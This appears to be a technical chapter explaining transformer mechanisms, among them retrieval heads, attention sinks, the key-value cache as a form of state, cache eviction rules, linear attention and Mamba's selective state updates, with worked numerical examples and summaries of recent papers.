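The circuit shows that attention does more than search the text. The induction head matches *urs* with information about the earlier *urs* stored at the next position, rather than with the earlier *urs* itself. Another head stored that information before there was any sign that the phrase would recur. The same happens for every token, and most of the stored information never matters. It is computed information about the past, but the network can always recompute it from the same tokens.

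### Retrieval heads

Induction heads need a repeated cue, but answering a question about a long document usually requires finding a passage worded differently from the question. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that do this. They inserted a sentence into an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked a question that only the sentence answers, a standard test called needle in a haystack. They counted a token for a head if the head's largest attention weight was on that token in the inserted sentence when the model produced it in the answer. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens counted this way.

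Across four model families, about 3% to 6% of attention heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Models derived from the same base had nearly the same retrieval heads, even after further training on long texts or chat. In the Llama 2 model with a context of 80,000 tokens, 12 heads were active in every test, regardless of the inserted sentence, while weaker heads responded to particular contexts.

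Wu and colleagues then masked heads so that they contributed nothing. Masking the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the test below 50. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect. In one example, the inserted sentence said the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With some retrieval heads masked, the model mentioned the sandwich but not the park. With all of them masked, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent and reasonable answer that isn't in the text.

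Masking retrieval heads also hurt answers to questions about recent news articles, reducing the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1%. Masking made little difference when a model answered general-knowledge or arithmetic questions directly. It hurt performance a lot when the model wrote out its reasoning first, presumably because each step has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps.

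These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and later work has measured retrieval heads differently. Wu and colleagues' score counts only literal copying, and *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) objects that it may miss heads that find a passage by its meaning. The alternative is to add up the attention weight a head gives from the question's tokens to the document containing the answer. According to *DySCO* (2026), researchers who use this measure typically keep the top 1% to 2% of heads.

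*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also questions whether there is a fixed set of retrieval heads. It applied the copying test separately at each generated token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were active in an average step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at some point. Of the heads active in at least one of two consecutive steps, only about 28% were active in both. Masking the heads active at each step damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number of heads with the best average scores. Masking 20 of the heads active at each step reduced accuracy from 1.0 to 0.0, although other heads became active in their place.

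The comparison is slightly biased against the fixed set. Lin and colleagues first ran the model normally, noted which heads had just attended to the correct token, and then reran the step with exactly those heads masked. That should hurt more than masking heads that are only good on average.

They also found that the model's final vector at one step correlates strongly with which heads will be active later, with a coefficient of 0.931 one step ahead and 0.915 two steps ahead. They interpret this as an internal planning mechanism, which would be much like state. A simpler explanation, at least for this task, is that a network halfway through copying a sentence can predict the next words, and predictable words tend to involve predictable heads. Later steps also can't read the final vector. Keys and values come from the inputs to each layer, and the final vector is the output of the last layer,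 so it affects the future only through the token it helps to choose. Lower layers may well hold similar information that later positions can read, but the correlation doesn't show that they do.

### Do the weights measure importance?

A large attention weight does not always mean that a token had a large effect. In the worked example, position A had the largest weight, but position C had the largest effect. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) cites Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) for the general point that a position's contribution is its weight multiplied by the size of its value vector.

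The best-known dispute on this question dates from 2019 and concerned recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace tested such networks on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed, and found that they usually agreed only weakly. They also replaced the attention weights in a trained network, leaving the rest of it unchanged, either by shuffling the weights or by searching for a very different set. The prediction often barely changed. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be treated as the explanation for it.

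Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each input while keeping the rest of the network frozen. This allows a great deal of freedom, and there may be no single trained model that would produce those weights. They therefore trained complete models to give the original predictions with different attention. They also replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On some datasets the network did about as well, so those datasets provide little evidence about attention either way. In another test, they took the weights from one model and fixed them in a simpler network that saw each word without its context. The original weights helped the simpler network, while the adversarial ones did poorly, so the original weights evidently contained some information about which words matter for the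 task.

Both results seem right, because they answer different questions. The learned weights contain information about the task, but a particular prediction may not depend on them. This is probably because a recurrent network's vector at one word also contains information about neighboring words, so the network can get what it needs from several places. This applies at least as much to a transformer, where a position deep in the network holds a mixture of much of the preceding text. The induction circuit shows that attending to the position of *leys* isn't the same as attending to the word *leys*. To find out whether a model used something, one has to remove or change it and observe the effect, as Wu and colleagues did when they masked heads.

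### Attention sinks

Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token, which is usually just a marker for the start of the text. This is the clearest evidence against treating attention weights as a measure of importance. Researchers call a position an attention sink if it attracts this much attention regardless of its meaning.

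The usual explanation starts from the fact that the weights must add up to one. If the three positions in the worked example all score −5, none is relevant, but the head still gives each a weight of one third and outputs 20, as it would if all three matched perfectly. A trained head can avoid adding this noise to the residual stream by putting most of its weight on a position whose value is close to zero. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that does this. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token, which has the smallest value vector. In the failed retrievals that Wu and colleagues studied, the retrieval heads also attended mostly to the first token.

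A more direct solution is to give the head an extra option with a value of exactly zero. Each head in OpenAI's gpt-oss model has one and learns its score. If that score were 0 in the example, the output would be about 0.4 instead of 20. Wang calls this ability abstention.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces the position of the attention sink to the causal mask. Every later token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself, and this makes the first token a stable place to put unwanted attention weight.

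Barbero and colleagues think that sinks, besides switching off single heads, help keep the vectors at different positions from becoming too similar to be useful. Each round of attention mixes these vectors, so the risk is greater in a deep network with a long context. Attention to a nearly empty position slows the mixing. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as *greatest* to *best*, the change spread much further through the network if they had removed the initial marker. If they are right, larger models and longer training contexts should also produce stronger sinks, and they found both patterns. By a strict measure, the share of heads with a sink was 46% in the 8B version of Llama 3.1 and 78% in the 405B version. Small models trained on contexts of 128 tokens had almost none.

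The size comparison rests on three models that may differ in other ways, and a need to abstain could also become more common as heads specialize. Removing the marker from a model that had always seen it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. This shows that the model relied heavily on the marker, but not that models need one, since a model trained without it reached a similar loss to the first model's 2.69 and formed its sink on whatever token came first.

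Whether sinks are necessary depends on the architecture. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) considers a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. It proves that a single softmax layer can do this accurately only if it puts nearly all its weight on the first token at every position without a trigger. With several layers, a sink must still appear in at least one of them. Attention whose weights don't have to add up to one can do the task without a sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing sinks need not make a language model worse. This is compatible with the proof, which concerns standard softmax attention, because suppressing sinks involves changing the design or the training. In Wang's experiments, for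 instance, sinks disappeared when the model had a query-dependent way to abstain, but remained when it could only shrink each value according to that value's own content.

Tests of such remedies in small models can be misleading. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that adding a gate reduced the average weight on the sink from 0.316 to 0.261. But the weight without the gate ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 across training runs, so the result was inconclusive. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the same mechanism had cut attention to the first token more than ninefold.

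Some evidence also suggests that softmax isn't the only cause of sinks. Ran-Milo notes that they don't appear in models based on Mamba, a recurrent design without softmax attention, but *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports one in Falcon-Mamba-7B that grows stronger with depth. Mamba has no attention weights in the ordinary sense, so the 2026 paper derives equivalent ones from Mamba's equations. The disagreement may be partly due to how sinks are measured.

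Sinks may also have more than one function. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds in image-processing transformers. The first kind has tiny values and switches a head off. The second has values of normal size and adds the same content to many positions at once. The two look alike on a map of attention weights, but setting the sink's value to zero had little effect for the first kind and a clear effect for the second.

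A sink that broadcasts could in principle serve as a shared memory by collecting information about the whole input and passing it on. This is possible in the image models because every position can attend to every other. In a causal language model, the first token can't do this because it never receives information from later tokens. If every text begins with the same marker, the marker's key and value in each layer are the same for every text. Up to 80% of the attention in a large model can therefore go to a vector that contains nothing about what the user wrote. The marker's share of attention does depend on the text, since it is larger when little else matches the head's query. But its content is fixed, like the model's weights, so Sun and colleagues describe such near-constant vectors as implicit parameters.

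## The key-value cache and what passes from one token to the next

Each time the model predicts a new token, every attention head needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The software could recompute them from the text at every step, but in practice it stores them in the key-value cache. The cache is therefore the most obvious candidate for a state that passes from one token to the next.

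### One decoding step

Serving software generates text in two phases, prefill and decoding. Suppose the prompt is *So long and thanks for*, with one token per word. In prefill, the model processes all five tokens in one forward pass, and the software stores the key and value vectors of every position in every layer. The model's output at the last position gives the probabilities for the sixth token, and the software picks *all*.

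Decoding then runs the network on one position only:

1. The model looks up the embedding of *all* and adds the position vector.
2. In the first layer, each head computes a query, a key and a value for *all*.
3. The software appends the key and the value to that layer's cache, which now has six entries.
4. Each head compares the new query with the six keys and takes the weighted average of the six values.
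5. The layer adds its attention output and then its feedforward output to the residual stream at *all*. The next layer does the same with its own cache.
6. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the seventh token.

The software keeps each position's key and value, which every later position may use, but not its query, which affects only the output at that position.

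With a key-value cache, a model produces a text of 1,000 tokens by running 1,000 positions through its layers. Without the cache, it would run 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 positions, or 500,500. Even with the cache, the model still has to compare each new query with every stored key.

### Why old entries stay valid

Caching works because appending a token leaves the vectors at all earlier positions unchanged. Pakniyat proves this layer by layer. The vector entering the first layer at each position depends only on the token and its position, so a new token at the end changes none of the earlier vectors. If the vectors entering a layer are unchanged at the earlier positions, their queries, keys and values are unchanged too. The causal mask gives the new token a weight of zero at those positions, so the attention output there is also unchanged. The rest of the layer processes each position separately,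 so the vectors leaving the layer at those positions are unchanged, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

Without the causal mask, as in image models where every position attends to every other, adding a token would change all the existing keys and values from the second layer on, so the cache would be out of date.

Pakniyat then states the result in Kalman's terms. Let $X_n$ be all the keys and values after $n$ tokens, $w$ the next token, and $z$ the scores for the token after that:

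$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w), \qquad z = \eta(X_n, w)$$

The function $\varphi$ appends the new entries, and $\eta$ computes the prediction. He calls the cache an exact state realization because $z$ is exactly what a full run over the text would give.

Running a model with or without a cache is mathematically equivalent, but computers round their results, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. The two runs add the same numbers in different orders. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, measured the effect in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B on school math problems, using 16-bit numbers. The two runs produced different text in every case, within 128 tokens, even when the software always took the most probable token. With 32-bit numbers, the differences in the text disappeared. A rounding error changes the chosen token only when two candidates are nearly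 tied, but the texts can diverge after one such change.

Chodavarapu and Xu conclude that cached generation is "fundamentally non-equivalent to recomputation". That is a fair warning about reproducibility, but it does little to support the idea that the cache holds something extra, since the rounding error reflects the order of the additions and gives later steps no more information about what the user wrote. Accuracy was higher with the cache in eight of nine conditions, which is hard to explain because there is no obvious reason for rounding to favor one side. They treat this as a sign that the difference is systematic, and it would be good to repeat the comparison with other software.

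### Many numbers, little information

In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 layers stores a key and a value of 768 numbers per token, counting all heads together. The cache therefore grows by

$$12 \times 2 \times 768 = 18{,}432$$

numbers with every token. A full context of 1,024 tokens takes about 18.9 million numbers, or 38 megabytes at 16 bits each. Larger models need far more. Oren and colleagues give 2.18 gigabytes for Llama 2 7B with 4,096 tokens.

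About 16,000 bits can identify all 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 small's context, so the cache is some 19,000 times larger than the text it comes from. Yet it contains no more information than the text, because the model computes it from the tokens by a fixed procedure. There can't be more possible caches than possible token sequences, and anyone with the model and the tokens can work out every number in the cache.

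"Information" here strictly means how many possibilities the data can distinguish. A printed table of logarithms is useful even though a patient reader could calculate everything in it. The cached vectors are useful in the same way, because they hold results the model would otherwise have to recompute.

### Is the cache the state?

Oren and colleagues say yes, and their definition makes the comparison with recurrent networks exact. They allow each layer $l$ of a recurrent network to have a hidden state $H_t^l$ with several rows, and write the update as

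$$x_t^{l+1},\, H_t^l = f^l(x_t^l,\, H_{t-1}^l)$$

where $x_t^l$ is the current token's vector as it enters the layer. With one row, this is an ordinary recurrent network. If the rows are the keys and values of all tokens so far, so that $H$ has $t$ rows after $t$ tokens, it is a decoder-only transformer. They call this an unbounded multi-state network. If $H$ can have at most $k$ rows, the network is bounded.

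Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, hold that the model is stateless between steps and that the tokens are the only carrier. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, one can read the board and add a single word. Formally,

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the text so far, $\oplus$ appends a token, and $M$ is a stateless function (they count the random seed as part of its input). They know about the cache, but point out that it carries nothing beyond what the model would recompute from the tokens.

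No experiment could decide between these positions, because they agree about every step of the mechanism. The software can continue generating as before if it loses either the cache or the earlier tokens. It can rebuild the cache from the tokens, and without the earlier tokens, $\varphi$ and $\eta$ still have all they need, which is the cache and the newest token. The software could also recover the lost tokens from the cache. An entry in the first layer depends only on its token and position, so one could compare it with the entries that all 50,257 possible tokens would produce there and find the match.

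Both the token list and the cache are states of the same process by Kalman's definition, and which description is better depends on its use. Levy and colleagues are right that the model has no private record beyond the text. But the whiteboard analogy understates what is available from earlier positions, because the person in the room sees only words. A later token can also attend to intermediate results that never became words, whether those results are stored or recalculated.

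If the system is a model that receives one token at a time and keeps its cache, its output depends on past inputs and it carries information between steps. Neither is true of a single forward pass over the whole text.

It is harder to say whether the cache is updated from its own previous value. Existing entries never change, but new entries depend on old ones, because the vector entering the fifth layer already contains what attention retrieved from the caches of the first four. This dependence only goes from lower layers to higher ones. A key in the fifth layer depends on older entries in layers one to four but not on older entries in layer five, and a key in the first layer depends on no older entries. A chain of updates inside GPT-2 small can therefore have at most 12 links, however long the text is, while a recurrent network adds a link with every token. Longer chains have to go through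 the tokens the model writes.

The same tokens produce the same cache, apart from rounding differences. Random sampling doesn't change this, because each sampled token becomes part of the sequence.

### The cache is not a minimal summary

Pakniyat also describes the cache as a "minimal sufficient statistic". He proves that it is sufficient but doesn't address whether something smaller would also be sufficient.

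By Nerode's standard, two histories lead to the same minimal state if every continuation gives the same result after either one. Parity therefore needs only one stored bit, which records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Suppose a transformer the size of GPT-2 small replaced the parity machine on inputs of up to 1,000 bits. After 1,000 bits, its cache would hold 18 million numbers, and its contents would be different for each of the $2^{1000}$ possible inputs.

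For ordinary text, how many contexts the model needs to distinguish depends on how small a difference counts. Two contexts rarely give exactly the same probabilities after every possible continuation, so if any difference counts, the model needs to distinguish nearly all of them. If we ignore differences too small to matter, many contexts can be treated as the same. For example, the exact wording of a greeting 10,000 tokens ago is unlikely to noticeably affect the predictions.

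In *Bottlenecked Transformers*, Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025) argue that the cache keeps more information than prediction requires. After 500 tokens, it still contains the complete cache from after token 20. The model's prediction for token 21 can be recovered from that, though it isn't needed to predict any future token. They also prove that good next-token prediction in training requires a cache with a lot of information about the text. This theorem supports their argument less than it may seem to, because a cache could hold a lot of information without holding more than prediction requires.

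Their remedy is a second, smaller network that runs whenever the model finishes a line of reasoning and rewrites some of the cached vectors in place. It improved results on math benchmarks by up to 6.6 percentage points. The gain is consistent with their theory that surplus information was the problem, but the second network also adds training and computation, which may explain the gain instead.

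### Truncation and the finite Markov chain

Once a text fills the context, adding more requires removing some of it. The simplest method is the truncation in Pakniyat's formula for generation, which drops the oldest token and runs the model on the rest. His result about the cache doesn't apply here, because it covers adding a token at the end, not removing one at the start. In GPT-2 small, every remaining token shifts one position earlier and can no longer attend to the dropped token, so the software has to recompute the whole cache.

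Truncation turns generation into a finite Markov chain, a random process with a finite number of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The state here is the entire context. The context determines the probabilities for the next token, and the context and the chosen token together determine the next context. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and contexts of at most $T$ tokens, the number of possible contexts is

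$$V + V^2 + \dots + V^T$$

which for GPT-2 small is about $10^{4814}$. Without truncation, the next token would still depend only on the current context, but there would be no limit to the number of contexts.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses the same equivalence to study the stationary distribution, the long-run probabilities that such a chain settles into, and how the sampling temperature affects how quickly it settles. Pakniyat proves that at least one stationary distribution exists, and that a model that always picks the most probable token must eventually repeat itself forever. There are finitely many contexts, so one must recur, and the model then produces the same tokens that followed it the first time.

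This can't fully explain why language models get stuck in repetitive loops, though he presents it as the reason. The theorem allows about $10^{4814}$ steps before the first repetition, so a loop that starts on the second page must have a more specific cause.

A Markov chain can have a large memory. Any computer with finite memory and a source of random numbers is a Markov chain over the contents of its memory. In a chat, the user's messages come from outside, so a Markov chain describes only the stretches in which the model writes alone.

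### When the remaining text no longer determines the cache

Recomputing the whole cache after each dropped token is slow. Software can instead delete the oldest cache entries and leave the others as they are, which is called a sliding window. This leaves the same text as truncation but a different cache, because the model computed the remaining entries while the dropped tokens were still in the context.

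Suppose the remark about peanuts has slid out of the window. Some vectors at later positions were computed by attending to it and may still contain a trace of it. Another conversation could have a different opening but the same last 1,000 tokens, and its cache would be different. The assistant might then give the two users different recipes even though the remaining text is identical. The cache is therefore state that can't be rebuilt from the remaining text alone, though it can be rebuilt from the full transcript if somebody kept one.

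The trace doesn't last indefinitely. With a window of 1,000 entries, a token can directly affect vectors up to 999 positions later, and in the next layer those vectors can affect others up to 999 positions further on. In a model with 12 layers, a token's influence inside the network therefore ends after about 12,000 positions. This is still the window machine, with a much longer delay, so Shalizi's finite-order Markov description needs a higher order here than the window size suggests.

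Work on document search gives practical evidence that cached vectors depend on the text before them. A system that often retrieves the same documents could save time by computing each document's cache once, in advance, and joining the caches when a question arrives. But each document's vectors would then contain nothing from the documents placed before it, and its positions would be numbered from the wrong starting point. *InfoFlow KV* (Teng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the positions and then recomputes the entries that the question attends to most, with the preceding documents visible. Recomputing them would be pointless if each entry held information only about its own token.

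Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, train a cache directly. They place a block of key and value vectors in front of the user's question and adjust them by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights frozen. When they trained the vectors to predict the text of a document, the model could recite it perfectly with 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache, but became worse at answering questions about it. So they had the model generate conversations about the document, and trained the vectors until its predictions matched those it would make with the document in its context. Averaged over their benchmarks, the trained cache matched the quality of having the full document in context, with 38.6 times less memory. One such cache represents a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few written resources, in a model whose context holds about 128,000 tokens.

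In general, no text would produce these vectors. A cache of $p$ entries can be set in vastly more ways than there are sequences of $p$ tokens, and nothing in training restricts it to the few settings that correspond to a text. Even someone with the original document would have to repeat the training, and would probably get slightly different numbers. The trained cache therefore stores information that the visible tokens don't determine. It also stays fixed during use, so it is more like an extra set of weights than a memory of the conversation.

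An ordinary forward pass over the text wouldn't reproduce the cache that Oomerjee and colleagues rewrite, but running both of their networks again in the same order would.

### Eviction and its costs

Long caches are expensive. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the peak rate at which Llama 8B generates tokens on one processor falls by a factor of 77 when the context grows from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. This is why engineers have put so much work into eviction, which limits the cache to a fixed number of entries and uses a rule to decide which to discard. Park, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *KeyDiff*, write it as a second update after each append,

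$$C' = \pi_N(C)$$

where $\pi_N$ keeps $N$ entries of the cache $C$. As *KV-Rescue* (2026) notes, later steps can't access a discarded entry unless the system recomputes or retrieves it.

Eviction makes a transformer more like an ordinary recurrent network, because the entries that can survive each step depend on which ones survived earlier steps. Park and colleagues observe that early mistakes compound. Some eviction rules also keep a running tally. H2O, from 2023, keeps the entries that have received the most attention since they arrived, so it stores a total for each entry and adds to it at every step. That total is recurrent state in the same sense as the parity machine's bit.

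Oren and colleagues call their rule TOVA (Token Omission Via Attention). When the cache is full, each layer drops the entry that receives the least attention from the current token, averaged over the layer's heads. The rule doesn't reserve places for recent or early tokens, but in practice it kept the first token, as one would expect of an attention sink, and some less obvious ones such as possessive endings.

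They tested TOVA on models from 2023 and early 2024 with a context of 4,096 tokens. The models had about 7 billion parameters, except for a 13-billion-parameter model that wrote stories. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, on a collection of books. With one eighth of the cache, TOVA's perplexity stayed within 0.4 of the full model's, while the older rules needed at least half the cache to do as well. For summaries, TOVA came within one point of the full model's score with an eighth to a quarter of the cache. On QASPER, where the model answers questions about details in scientific papers, it needed half the cache. GPT-4 also compared stories written with and without eviction. It preferred the full model's story in 47% of cases when TOVA kept 256 entries and in 6% when TOVA kept 1,024.

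Oren and colleagues conclude that transformers often behave in practice like recurrent networks with a bounded state. That seems reasonable for the books and the summaries. But perplexity is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are predictable from nearby text, so a model could lose every fact from the first chapter with little change in its score. QASPER is closer to a setting where a system must be able to answer any question about what it has read, and the savings there were much smaller.

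Park and colleagues tested several eviction rules on Llama 3.1 8B under stricter conditions. The prompt arrives in blocks of 128 tokens, and the software has to evict entries after each block, often before the question arrives. On a task that involves finding the passage in a long text that matches a description, the full model scored 99.5. TOVA scored 18.0 with 2,048 entries and 87.0 with 8,192, while their own rule scored 96.0 with 2,048. Their rule ignores attention and keeps the entries whose keys are least like the average key, so it doesn't depend on predicting from the current block what a later question will be about. *AvoKV-E* (2026) similarly objects that under attention-based rules, a low score for a new entry may only mean "not yet read". It adds that a rule based only on attention scores an entry by its key, although eviction also deletes the value.

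Most recent work concerns reasoning models, which receive a short problem and then write thousands of tokens of reasoning. For these models, the choice of rule may hardly matter. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, always keep the prompt and discard other entries at random, separately in each head. Across four models and six tasks in math, science and code, with the cache compressed about four to one, this did as well overall as the best scoring rule. They then tested other rules with the prompt always kept. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on 500 math problems, where the model scores 93.9% with a full cache.

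| Rule for what to keep | Accuracy, prompt unprotected | Accuracy, prompt protected |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent entries | 24.6% | 84.3% |
| Random entries | 45.9% | 87.4% |
| Most attention from the latest tokens (SnapKV) | 70.3% | 82.9% |
| The same, with a penalty for redundancy (R-KV) | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| Widest range of numbers in the value vector, then recent attention (VaSE) | 80.9% | 81.2% |

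Much of the scoring rules' apparent success therefore came from keeping the question in the cache. Wang and colleagues explain the rest of the result by redundancy. The model restates intermediate results as it works, and every head has its own copy of each token, so random eviction rarely removes every copy of the same information. When they planted a fact in the context, the model almost never retrieved it if only one head kept it, but almost always did if several heads kept it.

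Random eviction matched the best rule but still scored below the full cache, at 87.4% against 93.9%. The match also depends on short prompts. On the code problems, where prompts average 557 tokens, a scoring rule beat random eviction by about three points on the largest model. In a chat about a long document, the prompt is most of the text, so protecting all of it would save very little memory. Wang and colleagues concede that keeping a fact that is stated once and never repeated still requires a rule that looks at content.

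If a system evicts cache entries at random, two runs with exactly the same tokens can have different caches, because the text doesn't show which entries were discarded. If the difference affects a later prediction, the system passes even the strict test for internal state, which counts hidden tokens as part of the record. But this state is only an accidental result of what was discarded, and nothing suggests that a model could use it to store a chosen number.

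Eviction often makes a model's output longer. Kolawole and Smith (2026) found in *EpiKV* that under the strongest attention-based rule, reasoning that reached an answer was wrong about as often as without eviction. Most of the lost accuracy came from runs that looped until they hit the length limit. *AbridgeKV* (2026) reports that R-KV made outputs 40% to 69% longer on average, and that simpler rules, including a random one, lost 7 to 20 points on competition math. It attributes the extra length to models rederiving discarded results. A model can do this as long as the problem is still in the cache and the result follows from it. The remark about peanuts doesn't follow from anything else in the conversation, so the model can't recover it by writing more once its entries and their traces are gone.

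## Fixed-size recurrent state and selection in recurrent models

Eviction limits a cache that would otherwise grow with the text. Recurrent language models merge every token into a fixed-size state instead of keeping such a cache. Recurrent networks before 2017 did the same, but the newer models use update rules that allow faster training and better recall. One family of these rules is derived from attention, which makes it easy to see what a model loses by keeping its state at a fixed size.

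### Linear attention

Softmax attention has to keep every old key because the exponential ties each query to each key. The model can't work out a token's weight until it has both. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, removed this obstacle by changing how attention measures similarity. They apply a function $\phi$, called a feature map, to the query and the key separately, and then take the dot product of the results. Attention becomes

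$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} \big(\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)\big)\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} \phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)}$$

The factor $\phi(q_i)$ is the same in every term, so we can take it outside both sums:

$$o_i = \frac{S_i\,\phi(q_i)}{z_i\cdot\phi(q_i)}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \le i} v_j\,\phi(k_j)^\top, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i}\phi(k_j)$$

Neither $S_i$ nor $z_i$ depends on the query. The model can therefore keep them as running totals:

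$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top, \qquad z_i = z_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)$$

The matrix $v\,\phi(k)^\top$ contains the product of each entry of the value with each entry of the mapped key. Once the model has added this matrix to $S$, it no longer needs the token's key or value. $S$ is recurrent state in the plainest sense, since the model computes each new total from the old total and the new input.

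The exponential in softmax can also be written with a feature map, but the map's output has infinitely many entries. Katharopoulos and colleagues therefore describe any transformer layer with a causal mask as a recurrent network in theory, although with softmax the running total would be infinitely large. Oren and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a state that gains a row for each token. For their own model, Katharopoulos and colleagues chose a map that turns each entry $x$ into $x+1$ if it is positive and $e^x$ otherwise, so that no weight is negative.

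If GPT-2 small used linear attention with a map that keeps the vectors at 64 entries, each head would store a matrix of 64 × 64 numbers. Its 144 heads would store 589,824 numbers, apart from the small vectors $z$. The ordinary key-value cache reaches that size after 32 tokens and keeps growing. The linear state stays the same size and takes as long to update at token 100,000 as at token 10. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences, in experiments on images and speech rather than text.

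During training, the network can compute all positions in parallel, as a transformer does, because the sums give the same result in any order. This answers Vaswani and colleagues' main complaint about recurrent networks.

### Interference

According to *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024), plain linear attention is much worse than a transformer at modeling language. A small example shows one reason. Suppose each key has two entries, each value is a single number, and we leave out the feature map and the denominator, as many later models do. The state is then two numbers.

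Storing 3 under the key (1, 0) gives the state (3, 0), and storing 5 under (0, 1) gives (3, 5). A query with either key returns the right value, because the two keys are at right angles and don't affect each other. Storing 7 under (0.6, 0.8) then adds (4.2, 5.6), which makes the state (7.2, 10.6). A query with the first key now returns 7.2 instead of 3, because the third key overlaps with the first and contributes 0.6 × 7. Dividing by the denominator, 1.6, gives 4.5, which is closer to 3 but still wrong.

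Softmax attention keeps the three pairs separate and compares their keys with each query as it arrives. With the first key as the query and the dot products multiplied by 20, the scores are 20, 0 and 12. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, the gap of 8 between the first and third gives the first pair about 3,000 times the weight of the third, and the output is 3.001. Without the multiplication, the scores would be 1, 0 and 0.6, and the output would be 4.7. Softmax attention can therefore also mix its entries, but the entries stay intact, so a head with sharper scores can still separate them.

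Different histories can produce the same running sum. If the three values had been 6, 9 and 2 instead of 3, 5 and 7, the final state would also have been (7.2, 10.6). No later query can recover which values were stored, however the model reads the state. In Nerode's terms, the machine is in the same state after two histories that require different answers.

Yang and colleagues call this a memory collision. A state whose keys have $d$ entries can hold at most $d$ pairs without interference, because at most $d$ directions can be at right angles to each other. In a head with 64-entry keys, a 65th key must overlap with at least one of the others. In real text the keys overlap much sooner, because nothing forces the keys of successive tokens to be at right angles.

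### Mamba's selective updates

A running sum also treats every token the same way, so a greeting and a mention of an allergy both enter the total and stay there. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) addresses this by making the update depend on the current token's content.

Mamba comes from state space models, which borrow their name and their equations from control theory:

$$h_t = \bar{A}\,h_{t-1} + \bar{B}\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

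The earlier models of this type use the same matrices at every step. An input $x$ that arrived $k$ steps ago always contributes $C\bar{A}^k\bar{B}x$ to the output, so the model can weight inputs by their age but not by their relevance. Mamba instead computes $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ from the current token's vector. With a larger step, the state takes in more of the current input and loses more of its old contents.

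The simplest case shows how this works. Take a state with a single number, and set $A = -1$ and $B = 1$ in the continuous-time equations that the model starts from. The standard conversion to discrete steps gives $\bar{A} = e^{-\Delta}$ and $\bar{B} = 1 - e^{-\Delta}$. Gu and Dao compute the step size as $\Delta = \log(1 + e^{u})$, where $u$ is a learned linear function of the input. If we write $g_t$ for $1 - e^{-\Delta}$, the update becomes

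$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u_t}}$$

The number $g_t$ is a gate. When it is close to 0, the token hardly changes the state. When it is close to 1, the new input replaces the old state. Recurrent networks had used gates like this for decades, and Gu and Dao present them as a special case of selection.

To preserve a stored value for a long time, a recurrent model has to keep its gate almost completely closed to irrelevant tokens. If each one replaces just 1% of the stored value, about 37% of the original is left after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000.

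Gu and Dao tested the idea with the selective copying task. The input contains a few tokens to remember, scattered at random among filler tokens, and the model has to reproduce them. A model with a fixed update can solve the ordinary copying task, where the spacing never varies, by keeping track of time. When the spacing is random, the model has to distinguish the tokens to remember from the filler. An older state space model called S4 got 18.3% right, and the same network with input-dependent updates got 97.0%. Within the full Mamba architecture, the same change raised accuracy from 56.4% to 99.8%.

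They also trained two-layer models on the pattern that induction heads complete, using sequences of 256 tokens. Mamba still solved the task perfectly at about a million tokens, while no other method worked beyond twice the training length. (They could test the attention models only up to 16,384 tokens, because of memory limits.)

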